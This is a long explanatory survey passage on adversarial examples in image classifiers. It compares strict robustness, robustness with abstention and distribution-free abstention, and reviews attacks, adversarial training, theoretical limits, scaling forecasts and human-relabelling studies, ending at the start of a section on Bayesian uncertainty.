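# Adversarial robustness or abstention: what to require of a classifier under attack

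## Adversarial examples, abstention and three requirements one can set

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as lung scans into normal and abnormal. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task by adjusting internal weights based on labelled examples. A good one makes few mistakes on ordinary images. But someone who can alter an image can often turn it into an adversarial example, in which a change too small for a person to notice makes the network give a wrong answer with high confidence.

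People have a motive to fool some classifiers, such as those that recognise faces or detect malware. Anyone deciding whether such a classifier is fit for the job needs a requirement precise enough to test. One option is to require the right answer on every slightly altered version of a valid input. Another is to let the model abstain, or decline to answer, and count only wrong answers as failures. The same model can do well on one requirement and badly on the other.

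### One altered photograph

The best-known adversarial example is a picture of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each number in the picture by 0.007, some up and some down, and gave the result to the image classifier GoogLeNet. On GoogLeNet's scale, 0.007 is the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet's label changes from "panda" to "gibbon", as shown in the copy that *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints.

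Goodfellow and colleagues use simple arithmetic to explain why such a tiny change matters. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights and n is the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers. With ε at 0.007 and weights of magnitude 0.01, the total moves by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size would typically move it by about 0.03, because most of the changes cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but on this account they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

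The wrong answers can also come with high confidence. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a larger change (0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1) made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### The norm ball

To turn this into a requirement, one has to say which alterations count. The usual device is the norm ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a given input x:

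$$N(x,\varepsilon)=\{x' : d(x,x')\le \varepsilon\}$$

Here d measures distance. For images, the most common choice is ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value. Another is ℓ2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The most common value of ε is 8/255, where the 255 comes from how computers store images. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and each is a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so one level becomes 1/255. An ε of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every value at once by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 100, for example, can become anything from 92 to 108. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet.

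Even this small ball contains too many images to check one by one. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each, which makes 3,072 values. With 17 possible levels for each value, the number of images in the ball has about 3,780 digits.

The ball's size, ε, is meant to be small enough that a person would still give every image in the ball the same label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who could shift every pixel value by more than 0.5 could turn any picture into uniform grey. No classifier could then recover the correct label.

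### How an attacker finds a bad point

Since exhaustive search is infeasible, attackers use the loss function that trains the network. The loss, written L(θ, x, y), is large when a model with weights θ assigns little probability to the correct class y of an image x. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry for each pixel value, and the sign of that entry tells the attacker whether to push the value up or down. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the altered panda, pushes every value by the full ε in one go:

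$$\hat x = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

This is quick but crude, because the gradient at the starting image may be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the ball. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and works out the gradient afresh at each one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

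The symbol Π stands for a correction that moves any value outside the ball back to its edge. PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball, so with ε at 8 levels and α at 2, the earlier red value of 100 might start at 103. If the gradient keeps pointing up, the value rises to 105, then 107, then 109, which the correction changes to 108. If changes to the other pixels reverse the gradient's sign, the value goes back down.

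Attacks that take more steps fool the classifier more often. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. It classified 56.1% of images correctly under single-step FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, because a stronger attack may lower it. A lower bound requires a certificate, a mathematical proof that no point in the ball violates the requirement.

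There is some evidence that PGD gets close to the worst point. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better, but granted that isolated worse points might exist. Testers have since adopted more extensive attacks anyway. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, defaults to 100 steps of 2/255, and RobustBench runs a combination of four attacks called AutoAttack.

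All this assumes that the attacker knows the model's weights. If the model can abstain, the altered image must both produce a wrong answer and avoid triggering an abstention. A fair test therefore uses a white-box adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the model and its defence and designs the attack to beat both at once.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations δ (the changes that the attacker adds), drawn from a permitted set S:

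$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

D is the distribution of ordinary labelled inputs, and E is the average over it. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. The trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each to find a version with high loss, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those altered versions. The trainer then repeats the process, because the new weights have new weak points. Danskin's theorem implies that these steps reduce the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

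The choice of attack used in training matters. Goodfellow's team trained on FGSM examples and cut the error on fresh FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger values of ε, a network trained only on FGSM examples fits that narrow kind of change and has no resistance to PGD. Very small networks trained on PGD examples learned to give every image the same label.

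Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The architecture that reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with normal training reached 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained version kept 45.8% accuracy under attack, which its developers called significant but "still far from satisfactory".

### Confidence and two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier usually assigns a probability to every class and answers with the most probable one. That top probability is the simplest measure of the model's confidence, but it is not very trustworthy. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) notes, citing earlier work, that modern networks tend to be poorly calibrated, which means that answers given with 90% confidence are not right 90% of the time.

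A single probability also combines two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data, and more data would not remove it. For example, a pen stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7 stays ambiguous however many digits the network is trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned, so more data would reduce it. This kind arises when a digit classifier is given a photograph of a shoe, because it was trained on nothing similar. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) uses this distinction to study Bayesian neural networks, which average over many settings of the weights and can therefore estimate the two separately.

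The same distinction applies to the reasons for abstaining. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), separates ambiguity from novelty. Ambiguity covers regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and class, and novelty covers inputs unlike anything in the training data. The survey places adversarial examples under novelty. Using uncertainty as a defence rests on the same hope, that attacked images lie away from the training data and epistemic uncertainty should therefore rise on them. Whether it does when the attacker is trying to keep it low is an empirical question.

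### Coverage and Chow's rule

The standard way to let a model abstain is to give each input a confidence score and have the model answer only when the score is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers. It is best read alongside the error rate on those answers, since a model can look very accurate by answering only the easy cases.

How well abstention works depends on how the score ranks the inputs. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real models with an ideal one that ranks all its correct answers above all its wrong ones. With this ranking, a model with 94% accuracy could answer 94% of inputs without error. Real models fall short, partly because some inputs are ambiguous and partly because the ranking contains mistakes. Rescaling the scores without changing their order does not help at a given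 coverage. An attacker does damage by moving a wrong answer to the top of the ranking.

Chow's rule, from 1970, is the classic way to set the threshold for abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states it for any number of classes. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and an abstention has a loss of c. If the top class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1−p. The model should therefore abstain when p is below 1−c. At exactly 1−c, answering and abstaining have the same expected loss.

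When c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. The model abstains on an input whose top class has probability 0.7, because answering has an expected loss of 0.3, but it answers when that probability is 0.9 and the expected loss is 0.1. Most work sets c below 0.5, so abstaining is better than giving an answer that is more likely to be wrong than right. People who cannot choose a value for c can fix the coverage and minimise the errors, or fix an error rate and maximise the coverage.

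Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities it uses are the true ones, but an attacker can make them wrong. The MNIST network above gave its wrong answers with an average confidence of 97.6%. With an average that high, a threshold of 0.8 would have rejected at most 12% of those answers.

### The three requirements

Here f(x) is the model's output on x, y is the correct class and ⊥ is an abstention. The formulas for the first two requirements follow *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022), which uses them to relate detecting an attack to classifying the attacked input correctly.

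Strict robustness requires the correct answer at every point of the ball. The robust risk is the share of inputs on which the model fails this:

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\mathrm{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(\hat x)\neq y\}\Big]$$

The term in braces is 1 when the model is wrong at the altered input x̂ and 0 when it is right. Because of the maximum, the model fails on an input if it is wrong anywhere in the ball. An abstention is not the correct class, so it counts as wrong.

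Robustness with abstention requires the correct answer on the unaltered input and, everywhere else in the ball, either the correct answer or an abstention. The corresponding risk is:

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\mathrm{adv\text{-}det}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\ \text{ or }\ f(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big]$$

In both cases robust accuracy is 1 minus the risk.

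Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, propose a requirement between these two. They object that the second formula lets a model abstain without penalty on tiny changes, which it ought to be able to handle. One MNIST defence they examined had a robust accuracy with abstention of 75.5% at ε = 0.4, and it abstained on only 1.8% of unaltered digits. But for 99.3% of the test digits, some change no larger than 0.02 would make it abstain. They therefore add a smaller ball inside the first, of radius αε with α between 0 and 1. The model must answer correctly within the smaller ball and can abstain without penalty only beyond it. Setting α to 1 gives strict robustness, and setting it to 0 gives robustness with abstention.

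The third requirement drops the ball altogether. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, observe that real attackers do not bother to be subtle. People who want to get explicit pictures past an image filter will happily lay a large coloured rectangle over them. Let P be the distribution of ordinary inputs and Q any other distribution at all, including one that an attacker picks. The requirement is few abstentions on P and few wrong answers on Q:

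$$\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[f(x)=\bot\big]+\Pr_{x\sim Q}\big[f(x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\big]\le\kappa$$

where κ is a small allowance, and the bound must hold with high probability over the samples that the learner sees. Abstention is unavoidable here. If all the training inputs were copies of a single point, no learner could know the labels anywhere else. Note that the formula puts no limit on abstentions under Q. A model that abstains on every strange input can satisfy it.

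*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies the same trade-off when inputs arrive one at a time, some of them planted by an attacker. Wrong answers always count against the learner, but abstentions count only on inputs that weren't planted. The learner never finds out which inputs were planted.

### Scoring a hundred images

A hypothetical test set of 100 images shows how much the first two requirements can differ. When the images are unaltered, the model classifies 94 correctly, abstains on 2 and gets 4 wrong.

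| Images | Unaltered image | Rest of the norm ball | Strict robustness | Robustness with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | right | always right | pass | pass |
| 25 | right | always right or abstains, with some abstentions | fail | pass |
| 19 | right | a confident wrong answer somewhere | fail | fail |
| 2 | abstains | any | fail | fail |
| 4 | wrong | any | fail | fail |

Strict robust accuracy is 50%, and robust accuracy with abstention is 75%. The difference comes entirely from the 25 images on which the attacker can cause an abstention but not an error. Anyone who reads that a model is "75% robust" needs to know which formula produced the number.

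Results on unaltered images are a poor guide to how a classifier behaves under attack. Out of 100 unaltered images, this one answers 98 and gets 94 of those right, or about 96%. Under Chow's scheme with c at 0.2, the four errors add 4 to the total loss and the two abstentions add 0.4, which averages 0.044 per image. A model with the same figures could have a robust accuracy of zero.

The table also can't show whether a model meets the third requirement, because it covers only inputs near the test images. But an attacker who may choose any Q needs only one of the confident errors, because sending that input repeatedly makes the error rate on Q 100%. The model can avoid this only by abstaining on that input.

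The 2 images on which the model abstained without any attack count as failures, although the model gave no wrong answer. If such abstentions counted as successes, a useless program that abstains on everything would have perfect robust accuracy with abstention. Tramèr requires a correct answer on the unaltered input for this reason. Without this requirement, a developer could also raise the score substantially by making the model abstain on the 19 fragile images and everything near them, even though it would then classify 19 fewer ordinary images.

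Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, address the problem with two error rates. Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong or abstains on. Adversarial error is the share of inputs for which the model gives a wrong answer at some point in the ball. A model that always abstains has 0% adversarial error and 100% natural error. In the example, natural error is 6% and adversarial error is at least 23%, counting the 19 fragile images and the 4 that the model got wrong before any attack. A developer can then minimise a weighted sum of the two, with a weight that reflects how much worse it is to be fooled than to be unhelpful.

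### The case for each of the first two

The case for strict robustness is that it provides an answer as well as safety. If the requirement holds on an input, no permitted attack can change the output, so any system that relies on the classifier can carry on as normal. Abstentions can disrupt such a system. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a self-driving car that abstains on an altered "speed limit 60" sign may be unable to determine how to react and may need a person to step in.

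The case for accepting abstention is that in many jobs a wrong answer is much worse than none. Laidlaw and Feizi argue that a model only has to recognise that it is unsure for a car to slow to a controlled stop or a diagnostic program to ask for further tests. Strict robustness also remains out of reach on many inputs. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, but only 75.28% under attack at 8/255.

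## Finding out how much strict robustness can be achieved

The best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench fails on about a quarter of test images under attack. Doing better may be impossible, or it may take too much data, too much computation or too great a loss of accuracy. The requirement may also be wrong for some images, because the permitted changes turn them into pictures of something else. Whoever sets the requirement needs to know which explanation is right, since more training would be pointless if the requirement is wrong.

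For images, the evidence suggests that strict robustness is hard to achieve partly because it takes so much computation and partly because the requirement is faulty. None of the impossibility theorems below rules it out on real images at the usual ε. But reaching the likely ceiling on robustness by scaling up current methods would take up to a billion times more computation than the largest runs so far. The requirement is faulty for about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images, because people can't reliably label them after the attack either.

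### Current scores

Bunzel compares the models on RobustBench's four leaderboards with undefended ones. The table shows the most robust model on each leaderboard. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes.

| Data set and ball | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
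| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

One team built all four robust models in 2024, and the leaderboards contain no newer entries. The robust accuracy figures come from AutoAttack, so they are upper bounds on the models' true robust accuracy.

Certificates give lower bounds on robust accuracy, and the high bounds are for easier data. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) discusses an MNIST classifier with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. That figure is higher than any in the table, but a ball that large contains digits of other classes.

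The last column overstates how much accuracy models lose by being made robust, because the best undefended models also have better architectures. When Bunzel compared robust models with undefended ones of the same or a similar architecture, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of these comparisons use a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Only two robust models were more accurate than their undefended counterparts, both by 0.4 points or less.

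Robust models are nearly always less accurate. This may be unavoidable even with better training, or it may only be a weakness of the training methods used so far.

### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

The best-known argument for a law, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), uses a made-up task. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is a strong clue, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak clues, each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

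Let p be 0.95, d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses this average is right about 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03 when the label is +1, and the other way when it is −1. The average then points to the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The same change hardly affects the strong feature, whose value is 1 or −1.

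The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task, including ones that combine the two kinds of clue. If ε is at least 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

for any classifier with an accuracy of 1−δ on unaltered inputs. With p at 0.95, the fraction is 19. A classifier that is 99% accurate has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is 96% accurate has at most 76%. A classifier that looks only at the strong feature gets 95% on both.

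The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the features disagree. Suppose the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. This happens on about 5 of every 100 unaltered inputs with label −1, because the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time, and on about 95 of every 100 attacked inputs with label +1. The classifier can't tell the two groups apart. If it answers +1, it gets the 95 attacked inputs right and the 5 unaltered ones wrong, a ratio of 19 to 1.

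More training data would not help, since the conflict is in the task itself. The result assumes that the strong clue is sometimes wrong and that the attacker can completely reverse the weak clues. If the strong clue were always right, a classifier could rely on it alone and be perfect on both measures.

There is some sign of the same pattern in real data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy on MNIST when training images were scarce and lowered it when they were plentiful. We would expect this if standard networks use the extra data to learn weak clues, but it doesn't show that real images lack a strong clue that is always right.

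### How far apart real classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, object that the classes in this task overlap, whereas those in standard image sets do not. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class. The smallest such distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.212, or about 54 of the 255 pixel levels. An attacker at 8/255 who perturbs two images can bring them at most 16 levels closer, far too little to make training images of different classes coincide.

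The gap was also more than twice ε on the other data sets they tried:

- 0.737 on MNIST, with ε at 0.1
- 0.094 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with ε at 0.031
- 0.180 on a subset of ImageNet, with ε at 0.005.

A few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images had to be left out. Distances from test images to training images of other classes were similar or larger.

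If classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to a distance of r. It measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. In CIFAR-10, an unaltered image of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 54 levels from every other class. After an attack of 8 levels, it is at most 8 from the cats and at least 46 from every other class, so the classifier still answers "cat". This works for any attack of less than 27 levels.

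The proof doesn't show how to build such a classifier in practice. The classifier in the proof uses the distance to every possible cat, while a real one has only some examples, and a new cat may well be closer to a training dog than to any training cat. The measurements also cover only the images in the data sets, and with more images, some cats and dogs might be closer together. Yang and colleagues accept this, but note that such pairs must be rare if they don't appear in the test set.

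I find no way to rescue the strong reading of the trade-off from these measurements.

 At the usual ε, overlapping classes cannot be what costs robust models their accuracy on these data sets.

### Theorems that cover every classifier

Other researchers have tried to prove that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples. Most of the proofs use the fact that, in a space with many dimensions, any region that fills half of the space comes very close to almost every point in the other half. A classifier has to divide the space between classes, so most points end up near a boundary.

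Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, apply this to images whose values run from 0 to 1. Take a class c to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. Then a random image from that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

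where U_c is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere. It equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over all possible images, and it grows as the class becomes more concentrated.

The formula's result depends heavily on U_c. If U_c were 1, the formula would give at least 93% at ε = 0.5. Because at most one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes can take up more than half of the space, robust accuracy could then be no higher than about 16%. The best model in the table scores 87.28% at that distance. Unless AutoAttack misses most of the vulnerable images, real images must be far more concentrated than U_c = 1 implies.

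If a class is even modestly concentrated, the result places no limit on robustness to small changes. Suppose a class fills a smaller cube in which each of the 3,072 values covers half its range. U_c is then 2 to the power of 3,072, and the formula gives a positive probability only when ε is above about 18, which is about a third of the largest possible distance between two images (about 55).

The same formula applies for ℓ∞, but the theorem is even weaker there. At 8/255 the formula gives a negative number even when U_c is 1, so it rules nothing out. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes a related objection to all proofs of this kind. The proofs show that most points in a region are near its edge, but natural images might all be near the middle.

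Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the distance measure. They also point out that the theorem assumes the classifier labels every possible image. A classifier that can abstain might avoid the theorem's limit by labelling only a small part of the image space, though an attacker could still force it to abstain.

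Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, instead assume that a smooth generator produces the images from lists of random numbers, so that a small change to the numbers makes only a small change to the image. With a generator fitted to CIFAR-10, they calculate that for any classifier, at least 25% of images have an adversarial example within a tenth of the image's ℓ2 norm.

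A change of only 0.2% of the norm was enough to fool the adversarially trained network they tested, so the limit is about 50 times higher than what that network achieved. The limit also doesn't rule out strict robustness at 8/255. For a uniform mid-grey image, changing every value by 8/255 amounts to about 6% of the norm, which is below the limit of about 10%.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, connect robustness to ordinary errors. They trained a network on 50 million points to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million test points. Yet an attack that stayed on the inner sphere, where the true class cannot change, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. The closest two of 10,000 random points,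 by comparison, were 1.25 apart.

"Adversarial Spheres" studies classifiers that distinguish points on two concentric spheres, the inner one with radius 1. It proves that if a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1−μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a bound of 0.10, and cutting the error rate to one in a million raises the bound only to 0.21.

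The result applies only when the error rate is above zero, and zero error is possible on this task. A simpler network with a suitable architecture learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that is nearly perfect on the same spheres with a modest amount of data.

Real images also behave differently from the spheres. On the spheres, a classifier can gain much robustness only by making fewer ordinary errors. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yang and colleagues, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to 43.5% even though ordinary accuracy fell from 93.8% to 83.5%. The undefended network was clearly far from a geometric limit on robustness.

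### Data and model size

If a robust classifier exists, the next problem is learning it. The adversarially trained network that scored 43.5% on attacked test images scored about 93% on attacked training images. It had learned to resist attacks on the images it was trained on, but much of this resistance did not carry over to new ones.

One explanation is a lack of data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove that for a simple kind of data, robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm or model. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) states that when the points in each class are normally distributed, the number of examples needed grows by a factor of at least the order of √d, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. This is only a rough guide,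 because the theorem leaves out constant factors and the images in each class aren't normally distributed.

Better training can close part of the gap without new data. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, and the gap between training and test images shrank from 43 points to 26.

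Model size may matter too. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, study how smooth a model can be if it fits its training data very closely. Their measure is the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. A low L means that small changes to the input can't do much. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that

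$$L\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of input values and p is now the number of parameters. About n parameters are enough to fit n labels, but L is then around √d. Keeping L near 1 takes about nd parameters, which for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 is about 150 million.

The proof starts from the random noise in the labels. A model that fits the data too closely must be partly fitting this noise. Any given smooth function is extremely unlikely to match the noise by luck, and the chance shrinks exponentially as nd/L² grows. Finding a function that matches therefore requires a huge number of functions to choose from, and so many parameters.

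The law of robustness's main assumptions are that the labels are noisy, that the model fits them more closely than the noise warrants, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function is close to its average on nearly all of them. The law doesn't apply to a model that doesn't fit the noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* relaxes the isoperimetry assumption, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to several other kinds of data.

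The law is also less useful for choosing the size of a real model than the figure of 150 million suggests. In both the original and the 2026 version, the exact bound contains a factor of 1/512. For a CIFAR-10 model with only 50,000 parameters, this factor lowers the minimum L from 55 to about 0.1, which is no obstacle. The law describes how the necessary size grows, but developers can't use it to calculate how many parameters a model needs.

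### How much more computation would help

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, took an empirical approach. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

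N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, while E stays constant. In the full version of the formula, B and E also depend on how realistic the artificial images are.

The team used the formula to choose sizes for training and reached 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, about 3 points above the previous record. The formula also predicted the results for image generators that they had left out of the fit.

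The paper forecasts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited and perfectly realistic data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. The paper's best model took more than 10²¹ operations.

This forecast deserves caution because it reaches far beyond the data. All the networks had the same basic design and much the same training, so the formula can't account for a better method. The current record of 75.28% came from a technique that modifies a network after training, rather than from simply scaling up. The forecast does show that nobody should plan on reaching 90% just by adding computing power.

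### When the true label changes inside the ball

Strict robustness assumes that the correct answer is the same throughout the ball. If it isn't, a model that meets the requirement has to give wrong answers.

Tramèr and colleagues tested on MNIST whether changes within ε can alter which digit people see. For each of 100 digits, their program found a similar-looking digit of another class, shifted and rotated it to line up, and then moved the original towards it as far as ε allowed. They showed the results to 40 people and counted a label as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one. The label changed for 21% of the digits at ε = 0.3 and 37% at ε = 0.4. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand at ε = 0.4, the label changed for 88%.

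They then gave the digits to the classifier with 87% certified robust accuracy. It gave the original label for 96% of the program's 100 digits at ε = 0.4, as expected from its certificate. But it agreed with the people on only 63% of these digits, and on only 12% of the hand-edited ones. Although the certificate is mathematically correct, the answer it guarantees is often wrong.

Robust training made this problem worse. On the ε = 0.3 digits that people had relabelled, an undefended network's predictions matched the new labels 33% of the time, while those of a network adversarially trained at ε = 0.3 never did.

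These results are consistent with the finding that MNIST classes are 0.737 apart, even though at that distance balls of radius 0.3 around digits of different classes can't overlap. The 0.737 is the distance between digits in the data set, and the altered digits are not in it. A scruffy but readable "5" can be much closer to a clean "3" than a clean "5" is.

No single value of ε suits every image, so lowering it is not a complete remedy. A change that paints over a small object can have the same ℓ2 size as faint noise across the whole picture, though a classifier should react to the painted-over object and ignore the noise. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that always agrees with human judgement is as hard as the classification task itself.

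MNIST balls are unusually large, but this also happens at the usual ε on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack and asked three people and GPT-4 to label the attacked versions. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labeled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images. Of these, 39% clearly showed the wrong class, and the rest were too ambiguous to label.

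The model failed on 26.3% of the 10,000 test images. Invalid images account for 7.3 points of this, and the other 19 points are failures on images that people could still recognise. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy is 79.49%.

If people would have been right on every image the model got right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the 90% at which the scaling formula levels off, but it doesn't establish a fixed human limit, because the three people all belonged to the research team and the attack was aimed at the model. An attack aimed at people might fool them more often. Attacks on more robust networks also tend to produce images that confuse people more, so the share of invalid images could rise as models improve.

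Requiring 95% strict robustness at 8/255 looks like a mistake, because the classifier would have to give the original label to many images that no longer show the original object. A tester can remove these invalid images from the test set, as Bartoldson and colleagues suggest, or let the model abstain on them.

### Go programs, where the rules settle who is right

In the board game Go, an attacker may play any legal moves and the rules determine who wins, so there is no ε to choose and no doubt about the correct label. The best programs are far stronger than any human, so a lack of ordinary skill can't explain their failures.

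Earlier research had found that simple strategies could beat these Go programs. The most effective were cyclic attacks, in which the attacker gets the program to form a ring of stones and then captures it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker that the researchers trained against the defended program.

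The three failed defences show that robustness can be hard to achieve even when the requirement is beyond dispute, though they don't prove that a robust Go program is impossible. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the cyclic attack, which the defences were meant to stop.

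## Getting uncertainty from a Bayesian neural network

Strict robustness is unattainable on many images, so one alternative is to let the classifier abstain on them. Abstaining requires a score that indicates when the classifier is likely to be wrong, even on an image that an attacker has chosen. An ordinary network's top probability is a poor score for this because it can stay high when an attack succeeds.

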